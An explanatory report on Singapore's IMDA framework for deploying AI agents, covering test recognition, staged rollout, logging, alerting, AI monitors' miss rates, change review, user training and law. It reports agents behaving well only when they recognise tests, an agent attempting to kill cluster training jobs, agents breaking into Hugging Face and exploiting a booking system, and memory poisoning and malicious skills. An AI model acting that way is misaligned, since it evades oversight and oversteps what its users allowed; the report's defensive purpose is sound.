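A clean test result can be much weaker evidence if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent passes all 300 test runs, but recognises 80% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 60 provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. If those 60 are typical of real use, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 4.9%, or 490 failures in 10,000 uses. If it recognises every run, even 30,000 passes wouldn't limit the failure rate for behaviour it changes under test.

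In practice nobody knows the 80%. Testers can search an agent's recorded reasoning for remarks about being tested, but an agent may recognise a test without writing that down. More realistic data makes recognition harder, so the clinic could replay a week of old messages, with personal details replaced by plausible ones, against a calendar as untidy as the real one. Testers can also run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. A difference would be a warning, but finding none wouldn't prove that the agent believed the realistic version was real.

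Tests of system-level controls are largely unaffected by this problem, because a database that blocks an unauthorised account does so whether or not the agent believes the request is part of a test. The clinic can therefore trust a passed test of its access rules more than one of its agent's discretion, and set the agent's permissions accordingly before release.

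## Gradual rollout, monitoring and change control

IMDA expects testing to miss some of what an agent will do. Agents respond to whatever they encounter, and their surroundings change after release, for example when patients start asking about a new vaccine or a supplier alters a tool. When several agents work together, some failures may appear only after weeks of real use. IMDA therefore advises organisations to release agents gradually and monitor them afterwards. It gave the same advice in January, and version 1.5 adds a process for reviewing changes to an agent after its release.

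### Releasing an agent in stages

A deployer can limit an early release to certain users, tools or systems. The clinic could let one experienced receptionist use its appointments agent before the rest of the staff. It could let the agent read the calendar before letting it change bookings, or start with routine check-ups and add urgent scans later. If the clinic relaxes one limit at a time, it can more easily tell what caused any new problem.

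An agent that mishandles one message in 2,000 would still pass 300 tests without a failure about 86% of the time. If the clinic gave it all 10,000 of its monthly messages, it would mishandle about five in the first month. With a tenth of the messages, it would mishandle about one every two months, but the clinic would also learn more slowly and would need six months to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. A small release limits the damage from rare failures, but a month without a failure is weak evidence that the agent makes none.

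Starting with trained users has a similar drawback. They are more likely to notice and report mistakes, but they also tend to give clear instructions, so they may never trigger the problems that less experienced users will.

### GovTech's coding assistants

GovTech used all three kinds of limit when it gave coding assistants to its developers. It began in October 2025 with Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, and added Claude Code in April 2026. Before the release, it tested for common problems such as hallucination, manipulation of the agent and compromised MCP servers, and put controls in place against them.

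| Limit | First phase | Second phase, just beginning in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | GovTech employees only | Developers in other agencies, then outside vendors and contractors |
| Tools | The assistants' built-in abilities, with no MCP servers | Approved MCP servers, starting with the design tool Figma and later others such as the code platform GitLab; GovTech's developers get them first |
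| Systems | No critical infrastructure; lower levels of data access | Not specified |

GovTech started with its own employees because they were a smaller group in one organisation and it could train them. During the first phase, it set up central logging and monitoring and tried out a way for developers to reach approved MCP servers from a sandbox. It also had people attack these safeguards to check that they worked.

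In response to the first phase, GovTech fixed problems with network settings and simplified developers' access to MCP servers. It also offered the operating-system sandbox, where an assistant can run some commands without asking, so that people had fewer actions to approve.

A small release is good at finding problems like these, and they were easier to fix with a few trained colleagues than they would have been with contractors across the government. The second phase will also reach less experienced organisations. GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* reports that most Singapore agencies are still experimenting with coding assistants. GovTech hasn't published how many approval requests the sandbox removed, how many harmful actions its monitoring found, or what results it required before starting the second phase. A deployer copying the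 approach should decide in advance what results it requires before expanding, because otherwise it may expand out of enthusiasm for the tool.

GovTech is taking the same approach with AI Assistant Desk, a system for public officers. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that some officers were testing it before a wider release planned for later that year.

### What the log records

The first step in monitoring an agent is to log what it does. IMDA gives three reasons to keep a log: to step in while something is going wrong, to find the cause afterwards, and to audit the agent regularly. A deployer should decide which of these purposes the log will serve before choosing what to record, and give priority to risky activities such as payments and database changes.

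Version 1.5 recommends monitoring at several layers. Take one of the shop's misdirected refunds from the weekend when a faulty update made its payment-records tool return the wrong accounts:

| Layer | What the log records |
|---|---|
| User and agent | The customer's request for a refund on order 8812, and the agent's reply |
| Model reasoning | A plan to look up the account that paid, then send $150 to it |
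| Agent and tools | A lookup for order 8812, the account number the tool returned, and a payment of $150 to that account |

The shop needs the tool layer to see that the agent looked up the right order but received the wrong account, because the first layer alone would show only a polite reply to a reasonable request. Each entry should also record the time, the agent's identity and a number linking it to the other steps of the same job. IMDA suggests using existing standards for this, such as OpenTelemetry, so that the shop can follow an agent's work in the monitoring tools it already has.

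Software outside the model should write the log, because an agent that keeps its own record may leave things out. IMDA also advises making sure nobody can delete the record of a failure. One method is to store each entry with a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone changes or removes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. The shop should keep a copy of the latest code somewhere the agent can't reach, since anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the codes.

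A permanent log creates a privacy problem because it would contain patients' messages, which the clinic may later have to delete. The clinic could keep the messages in a separate store and put only reference numbers in the permanent log. It could then delete a message and still have a record of what the agent did.

### From an alert to a pause

IMDA describes three ways to decide which log entries need attention. The simplest is a fixed threshold. The shop might set an alert for more than five refunds in an hour to accounts that didn't make the original payment. That weekend the agent sent about seven an hour, so the sixth would have triggered the alert within the first hour. If the software had held that payment and paused further refunds, the shop would have lost about $750 instead of $60,000.

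A fixed threshold misses anything that stays below it. A fault that misdirected four refunds an hour would never trigger the alert, and over a 56-hour weekend it would cost the shop more than $33,000. Anomaly detection, the second method, compares the agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. If 2% of refunds normally go to an unfamiliar account, three in a row would happen by chance about eight times in a million, so a detector could raise an alert after the third. It could also raise a false alarm, for example if a bank closed a popular type of account and many customers gave the shop new details in the same week.

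The third method is to have another agent read the log and look for behaviour that is hard to define in advance, such as a refund that doesn't match the customer's complaint.

IMDA advises deciding beforehand how to respond to each type of alert. The shop's plan might look like this:

| Priority | Example | Who sees it | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | It looks up the same order four times | The product team, at a weekly review | It keeps working |
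| High | It sends a sixth refund in an hour to an unfamiliar account | The employee on call, immediately | Software pauses refunds until she has checked them |
| Catastrophic | It acts on an attacker's instructions and tries to open other systems | The cybersecurity team and a director | Software shuts it down and cancels its access |

The pause has to work even when nobody responds to the alert, because the shop has no one on duty at weekends. When an employee eventually looks at the alert, she can also use the log to see within a few minutes that every wrong account came from the same tool, and then call its supplier. Version 1.5 advises feeding such findings back into the agent's tests, so the shop could add a scenario in which the tool returns the wrong account.

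### Why most alerts are false

Serious failures are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Imagine 100,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 1,000 | About 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 98,990 | About 98,991 |
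| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. More generally, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless actions it flags, the share of alerts that are real is:

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When harmful actions are very rare, the false-alarm rate affects the share of alerts that are real far more than the detection rate does. Catching all ten harmful actions instead of nine would add only one real alert. For half the alerts to be real, the detector that catches nine would have to flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

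At two minutes each, a reviewer would need about 34 hours to check the 1,009 alerts and would see more than 100 false alarms for every real one. People don't stay attentive under those conditions. Security teams already get more alerts than they can investigate. According to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, GovTech is exploring agents that could investigate every security alert, because it currently has to prioritise a few.

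One remedy is to run the detector only where harm is most likely. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 actions are payments and messages to outsiders, and these include nine of the ten harmful ones. The same detector would then raise about 58 alerts, eight of them real. It would miss the tenth harmful action, so the shop should still log everything and check a sample of the actions the detector skips.

Another remedy is to check in two stages. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a fast AI check screens each risky action and a slower one re-examines whatever the first flags. On 10,000 real actions by its own staff, Anthropic found that the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of unauthorised actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. At those rates, the 100,000 actions above would produce about 400 false alarms and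 eight real ones, so 98% of the alerts would still be false.

The effect of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. If every false alarm stopped the agent, a job with 100 checked actions would have about a one in three chance of being stopped unnecessarily. Claude Code instead blocks only the flagged action and lets the agent try another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. It stops the agent only after repeated blocks.

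### How reliable AI monitors are

Anthropic's checker is also the best-documented example of one AI system monitoring another. Its miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| What the checker had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by the safety firm Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Dangerous commands placed in 1,053 coding sessions | 11% |
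| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 17% |
| Unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The first four results come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and they cover different versions of the checker. The last comes from an outside stress test summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Some of the actions tested were of a type that the checker doesn't review, but it missed 70% even of those it should have reviewed. The testers were looking for the checker's weak point, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

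The results suggest that AI monitors find it harder to judge whether a user has authorised an action than whether the action is dangerous. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it is harder to tell whether "clean this up" gave permission to delete a database than to tell that deleting it is destructive. A deployer can help by stating plainly what each agent is allowed to do, and by ensuring that nobody can approve the most dangerous actions with a casual remark.

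AI monitors still catch things that people would miss. Anthropic reports that during a long internal session, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed ongoing AI training work. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example, but its experiment with professional testers also favoured the monitor, which performed as well late in a session as early on.

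IMDA recommends having agents monitor other agents, but it doesn't discuss how independent the monitor should be. To keep the monitor from missing the same failures as the agent it checks, the shop could run the monitor on another developer's model, or rely on fixed thresholds for payments and use the AI monitor for everything else. IMDA also advises keeping some human review, so that someone may notice failures that no detector was built to find.

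### Monitoring at machine speed

Agents act so fast that an alert after the event may come too late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an elaborate monitoring system, which the company expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

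That is quick for a human organisation but slow compared with an agent. An agent acting once a second could take 3,600 actions in that hour. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, so nearly all of the delay comes before the decision. For actions that can't be undone, the check has to finish before the agent acts. Monitoring afterwards suits work that someone can reverse, such as edits to a draft.

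OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, though this varies a lot. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company concentrated monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest. It has since extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. A small deployer will also have to choose what to monitor, with far less money, and may do better to remove a dangerous tool than to pay to monitor it.

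### Fallback arrangements

For a catastrophic malfunction, IMDA advises considering termination and a fallback. The fallback has to cover the agent's work while it is off. The clinic could keep a simple program that sends reminders with fixed wording and have the receptionist change bookings by hand. It should try this for a morning in advance to find problems, such as a forgotten password, before an emergency.

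The monitoring can also fail. If the clinic's alert system crashes, the agent may keep running unwatched, and staff will think the lack of alerts means nothing is wrong. OpenAI built Control Room to stop model output if Control Room goes down. The clinic could likewise pause most of its agent's work when monitoring fails, since patients can wait an hour for a new appointment. But messages about urgent symptoms should then go straight to a person instead of joining a queue that nobody is reading.

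### Reviewing changes

An agent that was safe in March may not be safe in June, even if nobody meant to change what it does. Version 1.5 warns that small modifications can have large effects in a complex system. If the clinic's message-reading agent starts writing dates with the month first, for example, the booking agent may move a patient from 3 April to 4 March. IMDA therefore advises deployers to define in advance what triggers a review, and lists four kinds of trigger:

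| Trigger | IMDA's examples | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model updates, changes to tools | The supplier replaces the agent's model |
| Environmental | A new domain or business context | The clinic starts treating children |
| Performance | Anomalous behaviour, worse results | Patients report twice as many wrong bookings |
| Regulatory | New compliance requirements | A regulator sets rules on medical messages |

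The depth of the review depends on the risk. Minor changes, such as refining a prompt, can get a light review. Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

Suppose the clinic's agent passes messages about worrying symptoms to a doctor and answers the rest itself. The supplier offers a newer model. A model update is normally a material change, but this one affects which patients a doctor hears about, so the clinic treats it as critical. It keeps the old model running and gives both models the same test messages. The new model handles 97% of all messages correctly, compared with 94% for the old one. But the old model passed on all 60 messages that described chest pain in vague terms, while the new one passed on only 57.

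The new model is better on average but seems to be worse on the most dangerous kind of mistake. The clinic reopens its risk assessment and raises its estimate of how likely the agent is to miss an urgent case. It decides that staff will read every message that mentions a symptom and the new model will handle only the rest, starting with one receptionist. It also keeps the old version ready in case it has to switch back. To do any of this, the clinic needs a record of which model, instructions, tools and permissions were in use at each time. It also needs a contract that requires the supplier to warn it before replacing the model.

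New information about a model can be as good a reason to change its safeguards as a new model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In response, it required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, not just during training and evaluation.

IMDA's example of a minor change is open to question. If the clinic's only protection against disclosing diagnoses is a sentence in the prompt, someone who shortens the prompt may remove it. A change should be graded by what it could affect, regardless of who makes it or how few words it involves. Limits enforced outside the agent make grading easier because they stay in place when other parts change. Malay Mail reports that GovTech's controls on AI Assistant Desk, which can stop it deleting files or emailing outsiders, will remain even if the agency adds or replaces other companies'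 AI tools. With such controls, a careless prompt edit can't give the agent a power that the software withholds, though it can still make the agent less useful.

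## Informing and training the people who use agents

People who use an agent every day are often the first to see it go wrong, provided they know what it is supposed to do. The framework's fourth and last dimension concerns end users, whom IMDA divides into two groups. The first group deals with agents that act for an organisation, such as a shop's agent that handles customers' refund requests. The second uses agents in their own work or oversees them, such as developers with coding assistants. IMDA advises organisations to inform both groups and also train the second.

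The same person can belong to both groups. When the clinic's receptionist has the appointments agent move a booking, the agent is working for her, so she needs training. When she asks an HR agent how much leave she has left, she needs the same kind of information as a customer.

### What to tell users

IMDA lists five kinds of information that organisations can share. The clinic might give its patients the following:

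| Information | At the clinic |
|---|---|
| That the user is dealing with an agent | A line above the first message in the chat window |
| What the agent may do and decide | It can move a check-up but cannot give medical advice |
| How the organisation uses data | The agent reads contact details and appointment times, and the clinic deletes messages after six months |
| What the user is responsible for | Checking the date and time before accepting a slot |
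| Whom to contact | The name and phone number of the person responsible for the agent |

All five were in version 1.0, but in January IMDA asked organisations only to declare "upfront" that users were interacting with an agent. Version 1.5 specifies that the notice should appear in the user interface at the point of interaction, so disclosure in separate documentation is no longer enough.

Version 1.5 also suggests that, where appropriate, users should be able to set their own approval limits in addition to the organisation's. A patient might want the agent to ask before moving any scan, even if the clinic lets it move scans freely. Yan's experiment is a reason to keep the organisation's limits as well.

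A notice about what an agent cannot do is only as reliable as the control that enforces that limit. If the clinic tells patients that its agent cannot see their diagnoses, software should withhold the diagnoses from the agent.

Users also have to find and understand the information. On 20 July 2026, IMDA issued separate guidelines on this problem for consumer chatbots. Rajah & Tann Asia's *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* explains that existing information may be too technical, too simplified for marketing, or scattered across terms of service, privacy notices and blog posts. The guidelines propose a single "chatbot info card", which Marketing-Interactive compares to a nutrition label. It covers what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable it is, how it handles personal data and how to report a problem. A card for an agent would also need to list the actions it can take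 and say which are irreversible.

### Workday's factsheets

Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, gives this kind of information to people who use its internal agents. One agent helps screen job candidates, and another schedules interviews and orientation sessions. Users see a notice in the interface, such as Slack or Microsoft Teams, that the tool runs on AI and supports only a limited range of actions.

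According to the factsheets, the agents can compare candidates with job requirements, summarise profiles, send interview reminders and collect feedback afterwards. They cannot decide whom to hire or promote, or initiate changes to an employee's record. When an agent makes a recommendation in a sensitive process, it also lists the data it considered, the main factors and any uncertainties.

The list of things the agents cannot do is probably the most useful part, because a recruiter can see from it which decisions she still has to make. She may still make them carelessly, and the agent's explanations may mislead her.

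In its account, IMDA does not say whether job candidates, who have more at stake than the recruiter, receive the factsheets. It also provides no measurement of whether users read the factsheets or work differently because of them.

### Training people who work with agents

IMDA recommends three areas of training for people who use agents in their work. The first is basic knowledge, including how to instruct an agent, what it can do and when not to use it, for example with confidential data. The second is oversight. Users should learn to recognise common failures, such as hallucinations or an agent getting stuck in a loop after an error, and should get refresher training as the product changes. The third is keeping the skills that the agent might otherwise replace.

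Version 1.5 adds that users should have a way to report an agent's wrong actions. Without one, the receptionist might correct the same booking error every week while the product team assumes the agent is working well. With a button that sends the team the booking and her correction, she could report the error in a few seconds.

Training may not be enough to stop people from following bad advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI, including a trial in which a model's erroneous advice misled physicians even though they had trained in AI literacy. A doctor who knows that models make mistakes still has to work out which answers are wrong.

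The payments company Ant International tries to give its staff more control by involving them in designing the agent's work. Its High-Order Program framework, which it is still trialling, lets a user describe a goal in plain language. An agent builder turns the description into a step-by-step, plain-language specification that domain experts and compliance officers can read and edit. The builder converts the specification into code only after the user confirms it.

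IMDA gives the example of looking for reverse shell attacks, in which malicious code makes a victim's computer connect out to the attacker. The user may have no procedure for finding them because the code takes many forms and the connection can look normal. She can start by asking whether any outgoing connections look suspicious. The builder then proposes checks on file names, file locations and the addresses the computer contacts, with confidence scores. She revises the checks until she is satisfied.

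The finished workflow also checks its own results. It can try to reconstruct the original task from the output, compare the answer with those of other models, and check the format. If a check fails, the workflow tries again and notifies the user, stopping after a set number of failures.

A compliance officer who cannot read code can still notice that a specification omits a required approval, so showing her the specification is better than asking her to trust a finished agent. But a user with no procedure of her own is less likely to notice what the builder's version lacks, and she may confirm it because it looks thorough. The code may also differ from the specification. Ant International could test for both problems by running each new workflow on known attacks, but the case study gives no results from such tests.

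### When staff stop doing the work themselves

New employees usually learn a job by doing its simpler tasks, which are often the first that agents take over. In version 1.0, IMDA warned that staff could lose basic operational knowledge as a result. Version 1.5 adds that this loss threatens business continuity when an agent fails.

The clinic's fallback, for example, is for the receptionist to change bookings herself. That works while she remembers how she did it before the clinic started using the agent. Her successor may never have changed a booking, and may not know which scans need an empty stomach or which doctor is never free on Thursdays.

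IMDA advises organisations to identify the core capabilities of each job and provide enough training and work experience to preserve them. The clinic could switch off the agent for one morning a month and have staff handle the bookings. The agent would lose about a fortieth of its working time, and the clinic would also learn whether the fallback still works.

IMDA supports its warning about skill loss with a footnote to *Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. The study is an odd choice because it mostly found the opposite. The assistant raised the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 15% on average, and there was evidence that it helped them learn. During software outages, workers remained more productive than before they had the assistant. However, the quality of the most experienced workers' work declined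 slightly.

### Evidence on skill loss

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) supports the concern better. In its experiment, 52 software engineers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant. Anthropic, which published the research, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to find faults in an agent's code.

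Engineers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

A similar pattern appears in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, which corrected a flaw in the first, participants practised fractions with or without GPT-5 and then attempted three problems unaided. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the problems, and the others solved 77%. Within the AI group, people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Since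 the session lasted only about 15 minutes, the gap probably reflects missed practice and reduced effort more than the loss of an established skill.

Longer use can have a larger effect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved students' maths practice results by 48% but lowered their results by 17% in a later exam taken without it. Liu and colleagues note that a tutor designed to support students' own reasoning reduced the harm.

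Some results, however, suggest that using AI can improve people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

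Two studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies also disagree. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so another change between them may explain the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. This is how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

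| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. AI had helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but they neither kept the improvement nor became worse than before. The results do not rule out a moderate effect in either direction, partly because three of the seven less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last period.

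The experiments suggest that people learn less when AI does the work for them and may learn more when it explains. Because agents mostly do the work, they may pose a greater risk to skills than the tools in these studies, especially the colonoscopy software, which only highlights possible polyps while the doctor performs the procedure. None of the studies followed people who had handed whole tasks to agents for years, so the size of the long-term effect is unknown.

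An employer may not notice the loss of skill while the agent is running. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people did better with AI than they later did without it. The clinic therefore has to test its staff without the agent, because a month of correct bookings made with it is weak evidence of whether they could manage alone.

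Training also reaches only the people a company hires. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data showing that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers in the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. AI may not be the only cause, but if companies stop hiring juniors, they will eventually run short of experienced people who can check an agent's work. IMDA's advice on training existing staff does not address that shortage.

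### Personal agents

Someone who installs a personal agent on her own phone has no employer to train her or limit what the agent can do. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026), GovTech and IMDA issued a joint advisory for such users on 6 November, after Meta launched its Muse agent in Singapore. Much of the advice is a household version of what the framework recommends to organisations:

| Safeguard | In an organisation | For a personal agent |
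|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Permissions for each task | Connect only necessary accounts, starting with a secondary email account; keep banking, government and healthcare accounts separate |
| Human approval | Checkpoints for risky actions | Choose one-time approval over "always allow" |
| System-level control | Access rules outside the model | Set permissions in the apps; do not rely solely on chat instructions |
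| Monitoring | Logs and alerts | Check the activity history and revoke unneeded permissions |
| Incident response | A plan and people on call | Stop the agent, disconnect accounts and look for unexpected changes |

*Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* (Lee, 2026) suggests that users have one-time passwords sent to a separate account, because an agent connected to their inbox may be able to read them. It also advises users to check for new email forwarding rules after an incident, since these could keep sending messages to an attacker after the agent is removed. Users should also save the activity record before deleting suspicious memories or add-ons.

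The advisory also covers how using an agent affects other people. AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) reports that users should consider whether friends and colleagues would be comfortable with an agent reading their information, and should say when an agent has written or sent a message. They should not tell agents to bypass paywalls or login requirements. This rule would not have prevented the Australian gym case, where the agent apparently exploited the booking system without being told to. Requiring the user's approval before the agent changed anything might have prevented it, if the approval request had made clear that another person would lose a place.

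### What users can fairly be responsible for

The advisory tells users that they remain responsible for their agents' actions and may be liable for them, depending on the circumstances and the law. The framework's phrase "end-user responsibility" is also open to the objection that it shifts the burden to people who cannot inspect the agent or change its design.

The framework mostly answers this objection. IMDA says that human accountability "also extends to these users", but the recommendations that follow are for organisations, which should disclose what the agent does, train staff and provide someone to contact. None of this releases the deployer from its own accountability.

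IMDA gives double-checking all information the agent provides as an example of a user's responsibility, but users often can't do this. A patient can check that a new appointment suits her, but not that the agent read the clinic's calendar correctly. An organisation could use a notice of this responsibility to blame customers for its own mistakes. It would be fairer to ask users to check only what they know or can easily look up. Besides training, employees need enough time to check and the authority to refuse.

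The objection is stronger for personal agents. The advisory asks each consumer to do work that a security team would do in a company, and many will not do it. The provider is often better placed to act. For example, it could hide one-time passwords from its agent by default, which would protect even users who never read the advisory.

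## Voluntary status, existing law and use in practice

Organisations face no penalty for ignoring IMDA's framework and get no certificate for following it. The accreditation programme announced in October is for firms that test AI, so the shop could hire an accredited tester but couldn't get its refund agent accredited. The government doesn't seem to check who follows its guidance. In February 2026, Cai Yinzhou, a Member of Parliament, asked how it would audit AI models for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing and that it offered practical support through guidelines and testing tools.

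A supplier that advertises an agent as following the framework is vouching for its own compliance. A buyer should ask which measures the supplier adopted and what results its tests produced. The buyer can also write particular measures into the contract, which makes them binding between the two companies.

The framework might also matter in a negligence case if a court used it to judge what a careful deployer would have done. In August, Cai asked what standard of care applies to deployers of agents that act without human review. MDDI (2026) repeated the framework's advice on oversight and risk management but did not say whether following it would satisfy a court.

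IMDA expects organisations to choose measures in proportion to risk and to revisit them as they learn more. Large organisations are familiar with this approach. *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) reports that Guo Jinghua, a chief information officer in Singapore's armed forces, would not require strict human oversight of agents that retrieve information or do administrative work, but would keep a person involved in high-risk uses. Under a voluntary framework, though, each deployer rates its own risk and nobody outside the company has to agree with the rating, so a company that underestimates the risk will also do too little about it.

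### The whole cycle, applied to OpenClaw

In May 2026 IMDA released a case study that applies all four dimensions to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. People give OpenClaw tasks through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, and it can compile research, handle customer enquiries or debug code. IMDA's concerns include gaps in access control, add-on "skills" written by outsiders, and memory that an attacker can poison. The case study's advice draws on the experience of GovTech, CSA, Grab and Microsoft, which had all experimented with OpenClaw.

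Suppose the shop wants OpenClaw to draft replies to customers who ask about deliveries, and staff will send it instructions over Telegram. Taking one of IMDA's measures from each dimension, the shop could proceed like this:

1. **Assess and bound the risks.** IMDA advises against a single "all-powerful" agent. The shop sets up one agent that can only read delivery records and another that can only draft replies. It runs both on a spare computer with no access to the payment system.
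2. **Make humans accountable.** IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible. The shop's email software holds every draft until an employee releases it.
3. **Implement technical controls.** IMDA suggests attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions work. An employee tells the agent to open the payment system, and it can't. She then messages it from a private Telegram account that the shop never approved, and it answers her.
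4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** IMDA recommends training staff to avoid careless misuse. The shop teaches its employees not to install skills from strangers.

After the test fails in the third step, the shop returns to the first. The risk was higher than the shop had assumed, because anyone who found the agent on Telegram could have asked it for customers' addresses. The shop restricts the agent to approved accounts, repeats the test and only then lets staff use it for real enquiries. OpenClaw's default settings are permissive, so a deployer should expect to go through these steps more than once before the first release.

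IMDA also advises against leaving OpenClaw unsupervised for long periods. This is sensible for immature software, but it removes much of the appeal of an assistant that works while its owner sleeps. IMDA's summary of the case includes no figures on how often OpenClaw misbehaves with or without these measures, so a deployer can't tell which are worth the inconvenience.

### Laws that apply anyway

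In October 2025, three months before IMDA published the framework, Andre Low of the opposition Workers' Party asked for the government's specific plan to regulate agents. MDDI (2025) answered that broad laws and sector guidelines already covered many of the risks, and that many risks from agents were "extensions of existing challenges". Three of the rules the ministry has relied on could apply to agents in these ways:

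| Rule | Example | Status in December 2026 | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act | The clinic's agent emails patients' details to a stranger | In force | Financial penalty |
| Workplace Fairness Act | A recruiter's agent rejects applicants because of their age | Passed, but not in force until the end of 2027 | Directions or financial penalties |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines on AI risk | A bank relies on a vendor's agent without assessing it | Issued; expectations start in October 2027 | Demands from the supervisor, but no fine for the breach itself |

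The Personal Data Protection Act is the most useful of the three today. It makes organisations responsible for protecting the personal data they hold, whether an employee or an agent handles it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore PDPC fines travel agency for data breach* (2026) describes a case, not involving AI, in which an attacker extracted the data of 336,759 people from a travel agency's systems. The regulator fined the agency S$47,000 in October 2025, 22 months after hearing of the breach. The fine was about 14 cents for each person affected. One case is weak evidence about fines in general, but this one would give a company little reason to redesign its agent.

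The law also covers careless uses of AI that involve no agent. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reports that an employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses. But a data protection law doesn't cover every harm. If the clinic's agent cancels a scan by mistake, or the shop's agent sends a refund to the wrong account, the main damage is not a leak of personal data. The victim may have to rely on contract or negligence law, which brings difficulties of proof and liability caps.

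The Workplace Fairness Act will matter for agents that screen applicants or help decide whom to promote or dismiss. Parliament passed it in January 2025. Tay's *Parliament passes second Workplace Fairness Bill, paving way for roll-out in end-2027* (2025) reports that a second Bill, on resolving disputes, passed that November. According to Tripartite Alliance Limited's *Are You Ready for the Workplace Fairness Act?* (2026), the Act builds on existing guidelines that tell employers to decide on merit, and gives them legal weight. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Workplace Fairness (Dispute Resolution) Bill passed in Parliament* lists age, nationality, gender and race among the characteristics the Act protects.

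When the ministry answered Low, it listed this Act among the laws that covered AI risks, although the Act would not take effect for another two years. In its July 2026 reply, the ministry more accurately called the Act "upcoming". An applicant rejected by a biased agent can't use the Act until the end of 2027.

The ministry has also cited laws against online scams and against manipulated images of election candidates. These laws deal mainly with criminal activity and online content, so they would do little to help someone who lost their place on a waitlist to an AI agent.

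### Financial institutions

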